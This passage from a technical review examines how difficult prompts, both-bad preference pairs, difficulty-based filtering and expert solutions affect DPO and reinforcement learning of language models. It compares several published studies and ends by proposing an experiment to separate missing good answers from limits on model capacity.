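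Cai and colleagues got these gains while keeping the Beyond problems in training. In each round, a teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems, at least half of them Beyond, and the policy first learned to imitate those solutions. The reinforcement learning that followed always included the Beyond problems. When Cai and colleagues narrowed the training set, they removed easy problems.

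Their comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning makes deferral look less promising for the hardest prompts. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary training lowered the share of problems solvable within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the version with teacher solutions raised it by 9.8. Xiong and colleagues likewise found that preference training mostly made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Deferral may therefore work well for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 but poorly for one with a pass rate of zero, and eight samples are too few to distinguish the two.

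### What verifier results can show about preference pairs

Reinforcement learning experiments can show whether training on some prompts raises the pass rate on others. This matters for preference training because the pass rate determines how often a prompt yields a mixed pair, whichever algorithm the trainer uses.

Results from GRPO cannot show whether leaving both-bad pairs out of DPO training helps. GRPO makes no update when every answer fails, so removing such a prompt mainly saves computation. Removing a both-bad pair from DPO also removes whatever good or harm its update would have done. Prakash and Buvanesh could safely leave impossible puzzles in the mixture because those puzzles had no effect until the model began to solve some of them. With DPO, the same puzzles would have produced thousands of pairs that favoured one wrong path over another.

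A verifier also makes retesting easy. For a story or a piece of advice, a person or a language model would have to judge each of the eight answers against a standard. A "neither" option on ordinary comparisons could replace some of this work. If a judge applies the standard correctly, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.3 gets a "neither" verdict 49% of the time, so one such verdict isn't enough reason to set it aside. Three "neither" verdicts in a row happen 12% of the time at that pass rate and 73% of the time at a pass rate of 0.05. Deferring prompts after three in a row would set aside most of the hard ones without extra samples.

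### Losing the prompts that matter most

The strongest practical objection to filtering is that developers often collect hard prompts because they want the model to get better at them. Prompts the model fails are likely to cluster in certain subjects, so a filter can change what the model practises. Suppose 20% of prompts are mathematics problems with a pass rate of 0.05 and the rest are general requests with a pass rate of 0.5. The eight-sample test removes 66% of the mathematics problems and 0.4% of the general requests, so the share of mathematics falls from 20% to 8%.

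Gao and colleagues' results on GSM8K suggest that this can do real harm.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO on all pairs | DPO on the easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

All four models did worse with the filtered data than with the full set, and three fell below their starting scores. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop partly to the removal of difficult mathematics examples. They also found that Mistral often gave the right answer conversationally but lost credit for not using the required format, so the score exaggerates the loss of ability. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought its score back to 28.6.

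The drop was much smaller in Pang and colleagues' retest. Mistral scored 28.5 with the filtered pairs and 30.5 with all of them, and Llama scored 52.5 either way. Even the larger drop would not have shown up on AlpacaEval, where Mistral's win rate more than doubled. A trainer who filters by difficulty should therefore separately test the subjects that lose the most prompts.

Deferring prompts addresses the worry only if they later return to training. If the filter removes most of a subject's prompts, the model gets little practice in that subject and may keep failing the deferred prompts every time they are retested. Keeping or writing prompts of intermediate difficulty in the same subject would help prevent this. If the model still fails a prompt after several rounds of such practice, more waiting is unlikely to help, and the prompt becomes a better candidate for a solution from an expert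 or a stronger model.

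## Is the missing good answer the problem, or the model's capacity?

If training on pairs like 243 and 89 goes badly, the lack of a good answer may be the cause. The trainer should then supply one from a person, a stronger model or a longer search. But the prompt may instead exceed the model's *capacity*, meaning what a model of its size and prior training can learn to do from the data offered. In that case the model couldn't learn even from an expert's solution to the domino problem, and the trainer should drop the prompt or start from a stronger model.

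*On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried both kinds of remedy in one setting. Only dropping prompts helped, and the paper concluded that the model's capacity is the limit. This is the most direct test so far, but the lack of a good answer would explain much of what it found equally well.

### Hard prompts and three models

The experiments used about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The policy generated 10 answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and prompts with lower mean scores counted as harder. Xiao and colleagues built each training pair from the best and worst of five answers. They ran DPO either on the hardest quarter of the prompts or on an equal number drawn at random from the rest. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval and the average length, in characters, of the trained models'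 answers. The figures for easier prompts are averages over three random draws.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts | Answer length (hardest / easier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 | 1,502 / 2,112 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 | 1,718 / 2,031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 2,059 / 2,221 |

Hard prompts helped all three models, producing 54% as much gain as easier prompts for Tülu, 76% for Mistral and 96% for Llama. Xiao and colleagues take the shrinking gap as a sign that a more capable model can handle harder prompts.

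However, Tülu and Llama are the same size, and both started from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. Tülu had only been through supervised fine-tuning, while Meta had put Llama Instruct through several rounds of supervised and preference training. If Llama has more capacity in this experiment, the difference comes from better or more extensive training data. That suggests a trainer may not need a larger network to make hard prompts useful.

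The hardest quarter is also relative, so even a model that answers every prompt well has one. If most of Llama's answers to its hardest prompts were acceptable, its pairs did contain good answers, and the gap should close under the missing-answer explanation too. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how many pairs had two bad answers, which a mean reward doesn't show.

### What happened when they tried to fix the hard prompts

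Xiao and colleagues tried several changes to Tülu's training data. For the hardest 20% or 40% of prompts, they replaced the chosen answer with the best of 20 samples or with an answer from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They also tried training on easy prompts before hard ones, and dropping the hardest prompts.

| Training data | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, five samples each | 34.4 | 36.5 | 2,101 |
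| All prompts, easy ones first | 33.8 | 34.8 | 2,093 |
| Best of 20 for the hardest 20% | 33.6 | 36.1 | 2,129 |
| Best of 20 for the hardest 40% | 33.2 | 34.5 | 2,071 |
| 70B answers for the hardest 20% | 34.4 | 38.1 | 2,238 |
| 70B answers for the hardest 40% | 26.1 | 33.0 | 2,659 |
| Random 30% dropped | 33.5 | 33.5 | – |
| Hardest 30% dropped | 36.9 | 38.2 | – |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 35% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, and the first four rows are indistinguishable. The 2.5-point gain from dropping the hardest 30% is also modest, and Xiao and colleagues picked that share because it did best on AlpacaEval. But the gain is probably real, because dropping the same share raised the score by 2.6 and 2.3 points when they repeated the experiment with two other reward models, and dropping half the prompts raised Mistral's score by 1.8 points.

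It is less clear how many prompts to drop. In this version of the paper, dropping more than 30% lowered Tülu's score. A later version, *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, reports the best result, 38.9, from dropping all but the easiest 30%.

The gain was also much smaller on Arena-Hard, the benchmark with harder prompts, where Tülu rose from 39.2 to 39.8 and Mistral from 20.1 to 20.6. Dropping hard prompts improved general chat, but there is little sign that it improved answers to demanding requests. Neither benchmark measures success on the kinds of prompts the filter removed.

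### Two remedies that may not have supplied a usable answer

Xiao and colleagues say their failed attempts rule out low-quality chosen answers as the cause. That would follow if the replacements had been good answers that the policy could learn from.

The best of 20 samples may still be bad. If scores are normally distributed, it is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.2 for the best of five. At a pass rate of 0.01, going from five samples to 20 raises the chance of at least one acceptable answer only from 5% to 18%. At a pass rate of 0.3, the chance is already 83% with five. The larger search helps most at pass rates between these, such as 0.1, where the chance rises from 41% to 88%. Even then, the reward model has to score the good answer highest. If most of the hardest prompts had pass rates near zero, the experiment mainly replaced bad chosen answers with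 slightly better ones that were still bad.

The answers from the 70B model were probably better, though nobody checked whether they were acceptable. The score stayed the same when these answers were used on 20% of the prompts, but fell by more than 8 points when they were used on 40%. The same prompts did little harm when Tülu wrote both answers, so their difficulty can't easily explain such a large drop. Something about the new answers must have caused most of it.

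The most likely cause is that each answer's source revealed its label. On the changed prompts, the stronger model's answer was always chosen, regardless of how the two answers compared. *AIR* tested the same Tülu model with a similar rule, and the model ended up slightly worse than before preference training. Xiao and colleagues also used a β of 0.01, which makes DPO's limiting policy especially sensitive to such cues. Pan and colleagues' convergence formula multiplies an answer's weight by 1.1^(1/β) if the answer is 10% more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. This factor is 2.6 at β = 0.1 and almost 14,000 at β = 0.01. A single pass through real data stops far short of this limit, but the trained model's answers did become 27% longer.

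Xiao and colleagues could have run a simple control by using the 70B answers on the *easiest* 40% of prompts. If the score had fallen just as much, the mismatch between the two models would be the cause. A much smaller fall would have been evidence that the model's capacity was the problem.

### What a low mean reward measures

The difficulty measure can also rate easy prompts as hard. Comparisons don't fix the level of a reward model's scores, so they don't determine how an answer about dominoes should score against a birthday poem. Suppose the reward model scores short factual answers five points lower than long explanations. A request for a date could then count as one of the hardest prompts even if the policy always got the date right.

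Xiao and colleagues repeated the mean-reward ranking of prompts with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on absolute ratings, and the two rankings correlated at 0.72. More than 9,400 prompts were in the hardest quarter of both, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. The rankings for Tülu and Llama correlated at 0.68. Some property of the prompts must therefore lower scores across models and judges, but it could be their topic or wording as well as their difficulty.

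Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assume in *R.I.P* that poor prompts cause poor answers. A request might refer to a text that the user forgot to include, for instance, or it might be garbled, in which case neither a stronger model nor a longer search is much use. Their filter removes prompts based on the quality of the rejected answer and the reward gap between the two answers. It raised the Arena-Hard score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 8.7%, and that of the far larger Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from 67.5 to 82.9. If most of the discarded prompts had been too hard for the smaller model, filtering should have mattered less for the larger one.

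The gaps in win rate may also partly reflect answer length. In the first table, Tülu's answers were 29% shorter after training on hard prompts than after training on easier ones, Mistral's were 15% shorter and Llama's 7% shorter. The gaps in win rate follow the same order, at 5.3, 2.7 and 0.5 points. AlpacaEval's adjustment removes much, but perhaps not all, of the advantage of longer answers, and it cuts Tülu's gap from 13.3 points to 5.3. Alternatively, hard prompts may have changed the policy less, in both the length and the quality of its answers. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

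### Which disagreements survive a closer match

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, while Xiao and colleagues found that improving them had no effect. Both teams trained the same Tülu model on UltraFeedback prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval, but their scores aren't directly comparable because the starting model got 12.7 in one paper and 18.1 in the other.

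The two studies used different prompts and took their answers from different sources. Pan and colleagues improved the chosen answers to every prompt, so most of Tülu's gains probably came on requests it could already handle reasonably well. They also took the chosen and rejected answers in their main comparison from a range of models, which made the source a weaker clue to the label. These differences explain much of the conflict between the studies. Replacing mediocre chosen answers with better ones throughout the data can improve a general assistant, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this. It remains unclear whether better chosen answers also help on hard prompts.

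Another experiment by Pan and colleagues is closer to the 70B test. They added pairs whose rejected answers came from Tülu itself, making up 10% or 20% of the data. When the dataset's chosen answers were good, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10% and 39.2 at 20%. When they were poor, it rose from 25.8 to only 27.7 and 27.4. Adding a modest share of Tülu's own rejected answers did no harm in this experiment, so the steep fall at 40% in the 70B test looks more like a fault in that mixture than a general limit on what Tülu can learn.

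These results largely fit Geng and colleagues' finding that a difference in quality can be enough for a model to learn from. Training on the hardest quarter alone raised Tülu's score by 6.1 points and Mistral's by 8.3, so both models learned something from these pairs. Geng and colleagues also found that wider gaps in quality help up to a point, but Xiao and colleagues did not match their hard and easy pairs by the size of the gap. If five weak answers to a hard prompt tend to score alike, their pairs would be less useful for that reason alone, even if the model's capacity were not a limit.

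Gao and colleagues provide better evidence that size matters, since larger models trained on the same data benefited from more of their difficult pairs. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding on dropping data. But Gao and colleagues never gave a small model better answers for the pairs it found difficult, so their result doesn't show that smaller models couldn't learn from better data.

Qi and colleagues advise keeping the most difficult pairs. This need not conflict with dropping the most difficult prompts, because a difficult prompt can produce an easy pair.

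One disagreement remains even with the same starting model. Xiao and colleagues found hard prompts almost as useful as easier ones for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which suggests that filtering them out would gain little. Yu and colleagues report that filtering raised the same model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score by 9.4%. Their filter uses the rejected answer and the gap, while a filter based on mean reward would use all the samples, so the two may remove quite different prompts. Running both on the same data would show how much their choices overlap.

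### Newer experiments on problems that models almost never solve

Several studies from 2026 start with problems that are demonstrably hard for the model. Qu and colleagues selected theirs by giving Qwen3-4B-Instruct up to 128 attempts at each problem, of up to 32,000 tokens each. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a correct answer to only about 6% of the selected problems. Encouraging more random exploration didn't help, and neither did rewarding the model for getting at least one of several attempts right.

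After training with partial human solutions as hints, the model solved more of the original problems without hints. It had failed on those problems because it lacked a successful attempt to learn from, not because it was too small. But many problems remained unsolved, and for those the results don't show whether the model lacked capacity or the hint was unhelpful.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether training on easier problems would help the model solve the hard ones. They mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first than when it trained on them alone, but it soon stalled at a lower level. Mixing in problems with a pass rate of about 60% gave even worse results. With eight attempts per problem, the model trained with hints solved about 13% more of the hard problems than a model trained on any of these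 mixtures.

They attribute the stall to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving whatever already earns a reward. Eight attempts at a problem with a pass rate of 0.3 nearly always include both right and wrong answers, but at a pass rate of 0.001 they do so less than 1% of the time. Almost all the updates therefore come from the easier problem. In a test with only two problems, adding an unrelated easy problem stalled progress on the hard one. Adding a closely related easy problem slowed progress less, but it was still slower than when training on the hard problem alone.

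This weakens the case for deferring hard prompts until the model has learned the necessary skills from easier ones. Prakash and Buvanesh did see a model learn this way, but they used graph puzzles that a single method solves at every size, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

The form of a good answer seems to matter too. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) warns that an expert's solution may be so improbable under the policy that training on it directly causes large, unstable changes. Its method instead uses the expert's solution to guide the policy to a successful answer that the policy could plausibly have produced. *Reuse your FLOPs* found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned roughly as well from the openings of Qwen solutions as from openings written by a Llama model. An opening from an unfamiliar source therefore need not be harmful if the policy writes the rest. Xiao and colleagues'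 70B answers might also have been more useful as openings.

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) presents DAIL, a method that uses the model itself to help turn a small set of expert solutions into training data. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved olympiad-style mathematics problems from IMO-AnswerBench when it had 1, 8 or 128 attempts.

| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | DAIL |
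|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| 8 | 18.3% | 18.6% | 20.3% |
| 128 | 33.5% | 32.8% | 37.8% |

With DAIL, the model solved more problems when given many attempts, although its first attempt succeeded slightly less often. GRPO had the opposite effect. A benchmark that judges one answer per prompt, as AlpacaEval does, would not have shown the gain from the expert solutions. Better answers to the hardest prompts may have had a similar unmeasured benefit in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

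Model size still affects how well a model learns from text it did not write. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge programs. The smallest did worse than random guessing after off-policy training. Offline DPO trailed GRPO by 23.3 points at the smallest size and by 6.7 at the largest. Judging programs is a different task from writing them, but the result suggests that the two explanations overlap. A good outside answer could help a large model and harm a small one, so testing a remedy on a single model can't settle the question.

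### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests each response in turn on models of several sizes, using the same verified-hard prompts. In most of the reinforcement learning experiments, the models also learn nothing from both-bad pairs, so these experiments can't test whether to keep such pairs.

A suitable experiment would use problems with a strict verifier and an expert-checked solution, which would also rule out garbled prompts. The models would come from one family, range from perhaps 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and receive the same post-training. At one of these sizes, a second model with more extensive training would help separate the effect of size from that of prior training. A problem would count as hard if every model failed all 256 attempts at it. A random half of the hard problems would go into training and the rest into the test.

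Each model would then train on the same easier prompts, together with one of the following:

- **Keep the pair:** two wrong answers from the policy, with a judge's label. A second run with random labels would show whether the judge's choices taught the model anything.
- **Bring in an answer:** a verified solution against one of the same wrong answers. One run would use the solution as the expert wrote it, and another would have the policy rewrite it or finish it from a short opening.
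- **Draw more samples:** the first correct solution from a search of, say, 5,000 further attempts, with a person checking the reasoning. Prompts with no success would stay out, and the share that succeeded would be a result in itself.
- **Leave the prompt out:** only the easier prompts, once with nothing in place of the hard ones and once with enough extra easy prompts to match the amount of training.

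A second set of problems, with pass rates between 1% and 10%, would test the responses where a longer search is practical. The trainer would also need to tune β and the learning rate separately for each response, because settings that suit the policy's own answers may be too aggressive for an expert's.

The main measure would be success on the held-out hard problems, with one attempt and with many. A general chat benchmark would measure how each approach affects performance elsewhere. If a missing answer is the problem, verified solutions should help models of every size, at least when the policy can express them in its own words. If capacity is the problem, they should do little for small models and begin to help above a certain size. If solutions help when the policy rewrites them but not in the expert's wording, that would point to distribution shift.

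The test needs about 420 problems, with one attempt at each, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 1% to 4%. The shortest-path result that most favours keeping both-bad pairs comes from about 62. With another 420 for training, the experiment would need roughly 840 hard problems. In Cai and colleagues' mathematics set, each model failed 3% to 6% of the problems on all 256 attempts, so finding 840 in similar material would take about 14,000 to 28,000 candidates, and more if the largest model has to fail them as well. Sampling can stop at the first correct answer to a problem, so much of it would go to the 840 unsolved problems, which would take about 215,000 answers per model. Cai and colleagues generated up to 1.5 million answers in a single round.
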